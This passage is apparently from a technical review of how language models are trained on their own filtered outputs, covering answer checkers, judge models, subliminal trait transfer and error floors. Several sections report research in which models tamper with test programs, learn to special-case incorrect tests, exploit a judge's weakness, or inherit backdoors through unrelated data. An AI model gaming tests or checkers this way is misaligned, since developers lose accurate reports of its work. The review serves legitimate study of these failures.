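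The number of wrong revisions that caused the ten-point loss is unclear. If the 5,900 filtered revisions are the 6,500 unfiltered ones with the failures removed, fewer than one in ten was wrong. But He and colleagues do not say whether the filtered set was made this way, so the unfiltered set may have contained many more errors.

The last row shows that a filter matters less when the generator is accurate. After GRPO, the model solved about 91% of puzzles on the first attempt, so its unfiltered answers contained few errors. He et al. take this row as evidence that a model learns better from its own kind of text than from a stronger model's. But the GRPO-trained model was also the best of the three at Countdown; LLaMA-70B solved only 81% of the puzzles even with 16 attempts at each.

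In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on unfiltered revisions and another on unfiltered answers from LLaMA-70B, then applied GRPO to both. Both reached 0.91 on Countdown, but the copy trained on revisions did better on unfamiliar mathematics. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 40% of AIME 2024 and 47% of AIME 2025 at least once, compared with 23% and 40% for the copy trained on LLaMA's answers. A copy trained with GRPO alone solved 30% and 40%.

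Each AIME has 30 problems, so these leads amount to between two and five problems. He and colleagues also did not run the test with filtered revisions. Unfiltered revisions may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than another model's unfiltered answers, but filtering could well have improved them further.

This kind of filtering depends on a sound test. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the program that tests it. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples had passed by tampering. Better tests can fix this, but even a checker that never accepts a wrong answer leaves other problems in the data.

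### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a solution contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 and still ends with the correct answer, 45. A checker that compares only final answers accepts it, and training then makes the false step more likely. Xinyu Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, calls such solutions lucky guesses. Zhang's method, Verified Self-Improvement, keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

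1. The final answer matches the reference.
2. A program extracts simple equations from the reasoning and recomputes them. At least 80% must be right.
3. A named quantity, such as "total", must not change by more than half between two mentions that are more than two steps apart.
4. Counts of people or objects must be whole and not negative, and parts must add up to the whole where the program can detect this.

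Zhang applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In the first round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. Of these solutions, 46,836 had the right answer, and 30,983 of those also passed the other checks, which therefore removed about a third of the solutions with right answers. Zhang then trained the model on the remaining solutions and ran the process for five rounds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and, in the last column, on MATH-500, a harder test that was not part of the training.

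| Filter | Before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 45.5 → 41.4 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 45.5 → 46.2 |
| Right answer and reasoning checks | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 45.5 → 51.2 |

The answer-only filter was slightly ahead after one round, but the stricter filter overtook it in the second and kept improving. This fits Zhang's explanation that false steps enter the model gradually and build up. The amount of data does not explain the stricter filter's lead, because it had a third less data in the first round.

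However, the checks are looser than the paper's abstract suggests. Zhang writes there that the method recomputes every arithmetic step, but a solution with five equations can pass with one of them false. A solution also passes the arithmetic check automatically if the program finds no equations in it, as happened with about 22% of the correct-answer solutions in the first round. The checks usually miss false calculations written in words and sensible-looking sums that have nothing to do with the question.

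The checks can also reject good solutions. One that uses "total" for the apples and, four steps later, for the whole bill would probably fail the third check. Failures on the three reasoning checks overlapped about as much as unrelated failures would. The pass rates were 84%, 87% and 92%, which would give a combined rate of 67% if the failures were unrelated, and the actual rate was 66%. If the rejected solutions were careless throughout, more of them should have failed several checks at once. Zhang inspected 100 rejected solutions and estimates false rejections at between 1.8% and 3.5%. An audit of 100 solutions can only give whole percentages, so these figures are presumably shares of a larger total, and the error rate among the rejected solutions is probably higher.

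The improvement may have other causes too. By the fifth round, correct solutions from the strictly filtered model contained 5.8 recognisable equations on average, against 4.4 with the answer-only filter. Perhaps the model learned to write out its sums, which could help whether or not the old solutions were faulty. Zhang didn't run a control that discarded a random third of the correct solutions, which would at least have shown whether the choice of solutions mattered. The figures also warrant caution because the discussion section leaves the stability of the filters over many rounds "to be confirmed", although the results table covers five rounds of each.

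Zhang also paired solutions that passed every check with solutions that reached the correct answer but failed one, and trained on 4,426 such pairs with DPO. The loss starts at 0.693 in DPO and ended at 0.684, so the model had barely learned to separate the two. Accuracy after five rounds was 91.2% instead of 91.0%, a difference well within the one or two points that Zhang's evaluations varied between runs.

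### Too few examples from hard problems

Filtering answers also changes which problems the model trains on. With eight attempts at each problem, one that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 7.2 examples on average, while one that it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.8 and has a 43% chance of contributing none. In the Countdown data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 78.7% of the 8,000 puzzles at least once in 16 attempts per puzzle. The rest dropped out of training, which is why there were only about 6,200 examples.

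Statisticians correct for this kind of distortion with importance weighting. If the training examples follow one distribution and the developer cares about another, then for any quantity f

average of f over the target distribution = average of w(x) · f(x) over the training distribution

where w(x) is the probability of x under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. When every accepted answer becomes an example, problems appear in proportion to Z(x), so the correct weight is proportional to 1/Z(x). Each example from the 10% problem should count nine times as much as one from the 90% problem. This has two drawbacks. No weight can bring back a problem without any accepted answers, and a rarely solved problem may get a very large weight on a single solution, which could be a lucky guess.

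Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, borrowed the idea but estimated a different weight. Their method, IWSI, compares each self-generated example with a small set of human-written solutions, at most 5% of the size of the training set:

w′ = average loss on the human-written solutions / loss on the example

Here the loss is the SFT loss before training, so it is low for text that the model finds predictable. They then define

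DS weight = the larger of w′ and 1/w′

where DS stands for distribution shift. If the human-written solutions have an average loss of 2.0, an example with a loss of 0.5 gets a DS weight of 4, and one with a loss of 4.0 gets a weight of 2. IWSI drops the 20% of examples with the highest DS weights and trains on the rest equally.

The researchers tested this with Llama3-8B on arithmetic, logical inference and common-sense questions. Average accuracy over six tests was 22.1% before training, 34.0% after training on answers chosen by majority vote, and 40.4% when IWSI filtered those answers further. A filter based on a separate reward model also reached 40.4%. But when Jiang and colleagues followed the statistical theory and used w′ to weight the training loss, accuracy was only 34.2%. They attribute this to their rough estimate of the weights, which seems good enough to rank examples but not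 to set how much each one affects training.

The examples with the highest DS weights often had visible flaws, such as repetition, irrelevant information, missing essential steps, or a right answer reached by coincidence. IWSI therefore catches some of the same faulty reasoning as Zhang's checks.

It is less clear how much IWSI would add to a real checker. Majority voting lets some wrong answers through, and the share of wrong answers generally rose with the DS weight. Part of IWSI's gain probably came from removing these wrong answers, which checking against reference answers would also have done.

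IWSI also does not correct the shortage of hard problems. The DS weight depends on how predictable the text is, not on how often the model solves the problem. On GSM8K, high weights were more common for questions where the model's attempts gave different answers, which are probably the harder ones. Dropping high-weight samples could therefore make the shortage worse.

### Repairing failures to get more examples

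A developer can also get more accepted answers to the hard problems. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues had models revise their failed answers with an expert's solution in view. As in Re-ReST, correct first answers go straight into the training data, and each failed answer gets one repair, which has to pass a checker. If r is the probability that a repair succeeds, the share of problems that yield an example is

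S = Z + (1 − Z) · r

This can't be lower than Z, the share that rejection sampling gets from the same first attempts. The tasks were to count objects in a photograph, put four shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and read an analogue clock. The table gives percentages for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images.

| Task | Model size | First answer correct (Z) | Failed answers repaired (r) | Problems with an example (S) |
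|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3B | 65.85 | 76.57 | 92.0 |
| Jigsaw | 3B | 0.21 | 92.25 | 92.27 |
| Clock reading | 3B | 0.03 | 56.84 | 56.85 |
| Counting | 7B | 77.40 | 98.23 | 99.6 |
| Jigsaw | 7B | 6.09 | 94.0 | 94.37 |
| Clock reading | 7B | 0.67 | 64.97 | 65.2 |

At a success rate of 0.03%, rejection sampling would need more than 3,000 attempts for each correct clock reading.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of revision because it doesn't count the extra generation each repair requires. If the developer used that generation for a fresh attempt at the same problem, the yield would be Z + (1 − Z) · Z. Revision is therefore the better use of the second attempt when r is greater than Z, which is true on average in every row of the table.

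Most of the repairs, though, depended on telling the model the answer. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the expert's solution but no longer stated the answer in the instruction, the 3B model repaired only 0.6% of its clock readings and 2.5% of its jigsaws. A 32B model repaired 99.5% and 96.8%. The researchers warn that a model can copy the stated answer and adjust its reasoning to fit. A checker that compares only final answers would accept such a repair, so this method may return hard problems to a small model's training data but also add more faulty reasoning.

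Training on the repairs, as ReDraft does, nevertheless worked well. On counting, ReDraft raised the two models' accuracy by 12.8 and 11.4 points, while rejection sampling raised it by only 1.0 and 1.3 points, even though it had plenty of correct answers to use. Averaged over all three tasks, ReDraft gained 56.9 points and supervised fine-tuning on the expert's own solutions gained 52.9.

ReDraft also caused less forgetting. Scores on eight older tests fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 16.6 for SFT. Much of that difference comes from one run, in which the 7B model lost almost 62 points after SFT on counting. Without that task and model, the average losses are 1.6 points for ReDraft and 7.6 for SFT.

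Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the repaired text being close to what the model would write anyway. They measured its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For the 3B model, the median was 1.62 for repairs and 5.33 for the expert's solutions. This seems to conflict with IWSI, which can discard an example for being too predictable. But the IWSI experiments started with Llama3-8B, which scored only 7.0% on GSM8K before training and so could gain a lot from more human-like solutions. The ReDraft experiments started with capable models whose existing skills the researchers wanted to keep.

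### Traits that no single example shows

A checker tests one example at a time, but a whole dataset can carry a trait that is invisible in each of its examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
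2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on these sequences without the system prompt. The student is usually a copy of the same original model.
4. They ask the student a question about the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often shares the teacher's preference for an animal, although the training data never mentions one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A checker could find that every sequence has the right format and therefore remove none of them.

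Abilities and backdoors can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data. Number sequences also transmitted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In every case the student remained weaker than its teacher. For one task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, the effect was significant only when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Self-distillation trains on those probabilities, so it may transmit hidden traits more effectively than SFT on saved text.

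### Why a shared starting model matters

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though traits can pass between different models if the training prompts cover many subjects. A short calculation, loosely similar to a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, suggests why.

Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + εd, where d is the change that gave the teacher its trait and ε is small. On an unrelated prompt x, their outputs differ by about εJ(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The part of this movement along d is proportional to

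dᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d = ‖J(x)d‖²

which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on any prompt therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways. If the two had started from different weights, the same J(x) would not describe both, and the argument would fail. It applies only loosely to a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, since the prompt changes its outputs without changing its weights.

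In a closed loop, teacher and student always share a starting model, because the model learns from its own outputs. But a trait can only pass between them if they differ in some way. When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, written from the same prompt, the average first update is zero:

Σ p(y | x; θ) · ∇log p(y | x; θ) = ∇ Σ p(y | x; θ) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers y. The difference has to come from the filter, or from something that the generator had in its context and the trained model doesn't. Hints, constitutions and critiques are all examples. Removing them before training moves their benefit into the weights, but it can also carry along habits that the developer didn't intend to keep.

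### Honest programs that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with the tests included in the prompt, and one of the tests was wrong. In a problem about finding the smallest of three numbers, for instance, the expected result for 10, 20 and 0 was 20. A program could pass every test only by cheating, that is, by treating that input as a special case.

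The researchers added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and used a judge to filter out cheats. After inspecting the data by hand, they removed two or three more that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest programs. An ordinary test suite would not have worked as a filter, because an honest program fails the incorrect test.

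They fine-tuned the model on these examples with and without the system prompt, then tested it on new problems of the same kind. Training with the prompt made the model cheat less than before, while training without it made the model cheat more, even though every program it had learned from was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In the problem about three numbers, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the incorrect test, then wrote the correct function. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction when the system prompt is present, but without it the model learns to have them unprompted.

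To test whether a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini was responsible, Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o also cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the system prompt than with it, so at least part of the effect comes from the text's content, which any model can learn from. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a subliminal signal may also contribute.

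In the comments, one reader suggested that the filter had selected problems that were hard to cheat on, where the model might talk about cheating but not do it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, since even problems that are easy to cheat on usually produce at least one honest answer. Another reader objected to the post's claim that training on honest examples without the system prompt caused nearly as much cheating as training on cheats. The training on cheats included the system prompt, so that model was less likely to cheat without it.

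The researchers saw the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not believe it explains why leading models cheat today. They agreed with several readers that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable test, but they had not yet run it.

### How general the effect is, and what can prevent it

Others have reproduced subliminal learning, but not in every model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the central finding and reports that the strength of the effect depends on the trait, the task and the model. Narrowing the range of possible answers in the number task strengthened the effect, so restricting the output format does not protect against it.

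*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the GPT-4o results depend on LoRA. Even if the effect requires LoRA, it would still be a concern for self-training, where LoRA is common. Zhang used it in Verified Self-Improvement, as did Jiang and colleagues in their work.

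A student may also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. In an experiment with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often came to prefer colours similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself. A developer who tests only for the trait she suspects could miss this. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites work in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, so some of these traits may rarely show in use, which also makes them harder to find.

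The same paper describes two remedies. One of them, consensus decoding, requires several datasets for the same task, of which only a minority carry the trait. It stops the trait from appearing in the output but does not stop a model from learning it. It would be difficult to use in a closed loop, where one model writes all the data and there may be no majority of datasets without the trait.

Inoculation prompting adds the prompt that produced the trait to the training examples, so the model learns to show the trait only when that prompt is present. The developer has to know what the trait is, though in self-training she often knows at least the prompt, because she wrote it. Azarbal and colleagues in effect used inoculation when they kept the system prompt in their training examples, and cheating fell. But inoculation works against the purpose of much self-training, because if the constitution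 stays in every training example, the model is less likely to learn to follow it when it is absent.

One advantage of a mechanical checker over a judge is that a program comparing two numbers has no preferences to pass on to the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, which were scored by a judge with a hidden trait. The student picked up the trait through the scores alone, and the transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the differences in reward between judges.

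## Filtering by a model's judgement

When there is no reference answer or test, as with most essays and advice, a judge has to decide which of the model's answers to keep for training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improving systems rely on, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. The systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tended to use signals near the top.

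### How many errors get past a judge

Suppose a fraction q of the answers are wrong before filtering. The judge accepts a fraction β of the wrong answers (the blind-spot rate) and rejects a fraction α of the correct ones (the false-reject rate). The wrong answers it keeps make up qβ of the original set, and the correct ones it keeps make up (1 − q)(1 − α). Therefore

share of errors among kept examples = qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)(1 − α))

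| Wrong before filtering (q) | Blind-spot rate (β) | False-reject rate (α) | Errors among kept examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |

The last two rows describe the same judge. On hard prompts, 900 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge rejects all but 45 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers, so 45 of the 135 examples it keeps are wrong. Even a good judge can leave many errors in the data when correct answers are rare.

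The formula is simpler as a ratio of wrong answers to correct ones:

ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × β / (1 − α)

This judge divides the ratio of wrong to correct answers by 18, which lowers it from 9:1 to 1:2 on the hard prompts. The filter improves the data only if β is smaller than 1 − α. A judge that accepts 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones throws away data at random.

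The average error rate over a mixed dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the developer also has 1,000 answers to easy prompts, of which 100 are wrong. The judge accepts 5 of the wrong answers and 810 of the correct ones. Across both sets, only 5.3% of the kept examples are wrong, but nine-tenths of the errors are in answers to hard prompts, where the model most needs good examples.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifier gain" for the improvement in accuracy from filtering, which is q minus the share of errors among kept examples. In the paper's experiments, verifier gain predicted fairly well how much a judge improved a model's answers. It is less useful for deciding whether data is clean enough to train on. The gain is 28 points in the second row of the table and 57 points in the third, even though the third row's data is much dirtier.

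In practice, α is also higher on hard prompts. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and judges, and found that judges rejected more correct answers as problems got harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that judges in these experiments rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.49 increases the share of errors in the third row from 33% to 47%. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they may reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems.

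### Measuring the blind spot

Counting the wrong answers a judge accepts requires reference answers, so researchers measure β on tasks with references, which they hide from the judge. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes solve school word problems from GSM8K. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini saw each problem and solution and decided whether the solution was correct. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, and 55% of those from the 14B model. The results for the 7B, 14B and 32B models were too close to tell apart.

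The risky combination is a capable model with a weak judge. The researchers think stronger models make subtler mistakes, and the cheapest model had the lowest β in their measurements, although their abstract describes the blind spot as worst when both the model and the judge are cheap.

Part of the rise could come from how the researchers marked the answers. Even the most accurate models had about 70 of 300 answers marked wrong, which is a lot for a 32B model on school word problems. The researchers compared final answers by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based checkers were correct. If GPT-4o-mini rightly accepted such an answer, the acceptance would still count towards β. This would inflate β most for large models, which make few real errors.

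The general pattern is still well supported. Zhou and colleagues added a model-based grader to avoid marking correct answers wrong, and still found that stronger generators' errors were harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so β rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend. Weak models' answers often contain contradictions that are easy to notice, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

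A stronger judge accepts far fewer wrong answers. On the harder problems in MATH, Rajput and colleagues kept the 7B model as the generator and changed the judge. β, the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.09 with GPT-5-mini and 0.05 with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. If it caught 95% of the wrong answers, it must also have rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

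How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Rajput and colleagues study cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive model answers only if a judge rejects the first answer. A judge that rejects nearly half of all answers cancels much of the saving in a cascade. The same judge would work well as a data filter, because it would keep 54% of the answers and fewer than 4% of those would be wrong.

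Proofs are harder to judge than numerical answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, reports that the best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected 55.8% of invalid proofs. The model gpt-oss-120b rejected only 32.0% of them, though it accepted more than 95% of valid proofs. A rejection counted as correct only if the judge found the same error as the experts. Filtering requires only the verdict, and when judges were scored on that alone, rejection rates were 12.3 percentage points higher on average.

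### An error rate that the judge cannot see

Rajput and colleagues also ran a training loop based on a cascade:

1. The small model answers each question.
2. The judge accepts or rejects the answer.
3. The user gets the small model's answer if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, a teacher model writes a new one.
4. The small model learns from the teacher's answers to the questions it failed.

The experiment used the 7B model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In every round, the judge marked about 3% of the answers that reached users as wrong, while checking them against the references put the figure between 14% and 32%. Without any training, the error rate measured against the references stayed near 13%.

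The judge's estimate of how many answers were faulty was almost certain to be low, because users see only answers that the judge has already accepted or that the teacher wrote. When the same judge reviews these answers again, it can find little fault except with the teacher's. The estimate would therefore stay low whether the small model was improving or getting worse.

In this case it was getting worse. The researchers tried the loop on a 1.5B and a 7B model, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B as teachers, and never improved the small model. With enough rounds its error rate reached 100%, because training on hard problems in another model's style broke the format of its answers. This complicates the comparison, since a judge may reasonably accept a correct answer in a broken format while exact matching marks it wrong. The runs also used a single random seed, so the error rate could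 change differently from round to round in a repeat. The gap between 3% and 32% is probably too large to be due to chance, but formatting may explain some of it.

Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly comparing a small sample of answers with references that the judge has not seen. In a task without references, people would have to label that sample.

### The proposed error floor

The same paper proposes a limit on what this kind of loop can achieve. At the start, the judge catches a share q₀(1 − β₀) of the answers as errors and misses a share q₀β₀. Training corrects only the errors that the judge catches. If it eventually removes all of them and does nothing to the others, the remaining error rate is

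error floor = q₀β₀

With q₀ = 0.30 and β₀ = 0.40, errors would fall from 30% to 12% and stay there.

In reality, learning to avoid one mistake can also prevent similar ones that the judge would have missed. Let s be the size of this spillover, so that every point of detected error that training removes also takes away s points of undetected error. Over all the rounds, training removes q₀(1 − β₀) of detected error in total, which gives

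remaining error = q₀β₀ − s · q₀(1 − β₀)

or zero if the result is negative. In the example, s = 0.5 would lower the floor from 12% to 3%. So q₀β₀ is an upper limit for this loop, and it could be far above the real result.

The limit can fail if the model also trains on answers the judge has accepted, as in most of the loops described so far. Each accepted error then becomes a training target, which may make the model more likely to repeat it.

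Rajput and colleagues simulated these loops with a simple classifier instead of a language model. The judge accepted anything in one fixed region of the inputs and was accurate elsewhere. The starting values were q₀ = 0.438 and β₀ = 0.764, so the predicted floor was 33.4%. The table gives percentages after eight rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

| Simulated loop | Errors that reach users | Errors the classifier makes |
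|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.4 | 43.8 |
| Training on corrections | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| Training on corrections and accepted answers | 29.6 | 35.6 |
| Training on corrections, perfect judge | 0 | 28.3 |

The errors that reached users leveled off above zero, but well below the predicted 33.4%. The spillover was about 0.83, high enough that the earlier example would have no floor. Training on accepted answers did more harm than the judge's blind spot alone. The last column shows the results for a developer who plans to use the trained model without a judge. With corrections only, the imperfect judge made the result 2.1 points worse than a perfect one did, and adding the accepted answers made it another 5.2 points worse.

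The floor comes from algebra and simulation. Rajput and colleagues did not observe it in a real language model, because it applies to loops that improve the model and none of their loops did. The derivation also assumes that the judge always misses the same kinds of error. Stronger models seem to make errors that are harder to catch, so a real loop that improves the model could leave it with a larger share of errors that the judge misses.

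### Why a model misses its own mistakes

The easiest model to use as a judge is the generator itself, but if it judges an answer by solving the problem again, it will often repeat its mistake.

Suppose the correct answer is 48, and the model writes 46 in 80% of its attempts and 48 in the other 20%. As a judge, it solves the problem again and accepts any answer that matches its new one. It then accepts 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. By the formula, 94% of the kept examples are wrong, up from 80% before filtering. Now suppose the judge is a different model that is also wrong 80% of the time, but its wrong answer is always 52. Because it doesn't share the generator's mistake, it never accepts 46, and every example it keeps is correct.

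*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of the other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

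When the models answered the question again without seeing the first answer, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. In a more specific test, the model identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method based on answering again. Medical images are unusually difficult, though. The judges accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, and false acceptances were 22 to 34 points more common than on general image questions.

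Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They tested 37 models on nine tasks, from Sudoku to general knowledge. Filtering helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the judge came from another model family. Models more often accepted each other's mistakes when their solutions were more similar, whether or not they came from the same family. Filtering also helped more in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

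Shared weights may not be the only reason a model has trouble catching its own errors. Models such as Qwen3 already check their work while answering, and Lu and colleagues found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of its solutions. The model has already missed any error that remains, so a second check is less likely to catch it. Judging their own answers was somewhat more useful for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which used such phrases in only 1–2% of solutions.

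*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and on most problems they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But if 70% of the steps are correct, a judge that approves every step is also right 70% of the time. Exceeding that share shows only that the models catch some of their own errors, and they could still miss most of them.

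Shared mistakes are also more harmful in training than random ones, which partly cancel out. Gupta and Joshi reviewed reinforcement learning experiments in which the reward was sometimes wrong. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Consistent errors can instead teach the model a habit. When one judge approved answers that merely opened like reasoning, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Training once on filtered answers gives a model less opportunity to learn to exploit such a weakness than repeatedly trying new answers against the judge, but a closed loop adds another opportunity in each round.

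### Training a better judge

The main reply to these results is that most of them concern models without special training as judges. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a model to find errors in its own answers. They start from the observation that a model often can't find a flaw unaided but can when it has a correct solution to compare with. Their method uses this difference for self-distillation:

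1. The generator writes an answer to a problem that has a reference solution.
2. The judge reads the problem and the answer, then writes a verdict and an explanation.
3. Training moves the judge towards a copy of itself that also sees the reference solution. A reward from reinforcement learning also encourages correct verdicts.

After training, the judge works without the reference.

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge. The generator revised its answer whenever the judge rejected it, for up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-8B had failed the "hardest" problems in all 32 attempts and had solved the "hard" ones less than 20% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in science.

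| Science questions | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained judge | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained judge | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no judge | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The gains were smaller in mathematics. On the hard problems, the trained judge raised accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. The abstract's claim that accuracy "roughly doubles" holds only for the hardest problems, where the final score was 5.5%.

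The training method mattered, since fine-tuning the judge on explanations written by the copy that saw the reference brought no gain, and rewarding only correct verdicts brought little. The trained judge also wrote more useful explanations. Even when the researchers replaced all verdicts with the true ones, the trained judge's explanations raised accuracy on hard problems by 3.2 points more than the untrained judge's.

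When both judges accepted the same share of answers, those the trained judge accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct, which is the most important result for filtering. This is strong evidence that a judge with the same weights as the generator doesn't necessarily have the same blind spots. But on problems the generator almost never solves, most of the accepted answers can still be wrong even when the selection is five times as accurate, as in the third row of the first table.

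Wu and Raghunathan used the judge only to supply feedback, not to choose training data. They trained the generator on its revisions with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on comparing final answers with references. This raised the accuracy of its first answers on hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7%. Most of the gain in first answers remained when the generator wrote its own feedback instead. Averaged over both sets of problems, first-answer accuracy then rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained judge.

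The method also needs reference solutions during training, so it can't directly produce a judge for essays or advice. A developer could train the judge on mathematics and hope it becomes more critical in general, but Wu and Raghunathan leave tasks beyond mathematics and science as an open question.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs instead of using reference solutions. They trained a judge to predict the scores: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The judge could be rewarded for a correct score even if the problems it described weren't real, so they trained a second judge to check them. The second judge's average rating of the first judge's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

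The researchers then used the judge's scores to train a proof generator. At first, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws, so they also rewarded it for assessing itself accurately. The final model could both write and judge proofs. Using a lot of computation to generate and check candidate proofs, it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to experts who marked its work. The judge guided training successfully without reference solutions, but this depended on experts at the start and on a subject where they largely agree about what counts as an error.

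### Thresholds, panels and abstention

A developer who can't train a judge can still make the filter stricter, most simply by asking the judge for a score and keeping only answers above a threshold. Reflect similarly uses the model's own ratings to choose which answers to revise. Raising the threshold lowers β and raises α, but the data gets cleaner only if β/(1 − α) falls. If a stricter threshold lowers β from 0.40 to 0.20 but raises α from 0.10 to 0.55, the filter keeps half as many correct examples and the share of errors in the data stays the same.

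*DKL* (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B rate question-and-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 10. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed. It reduced one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554.

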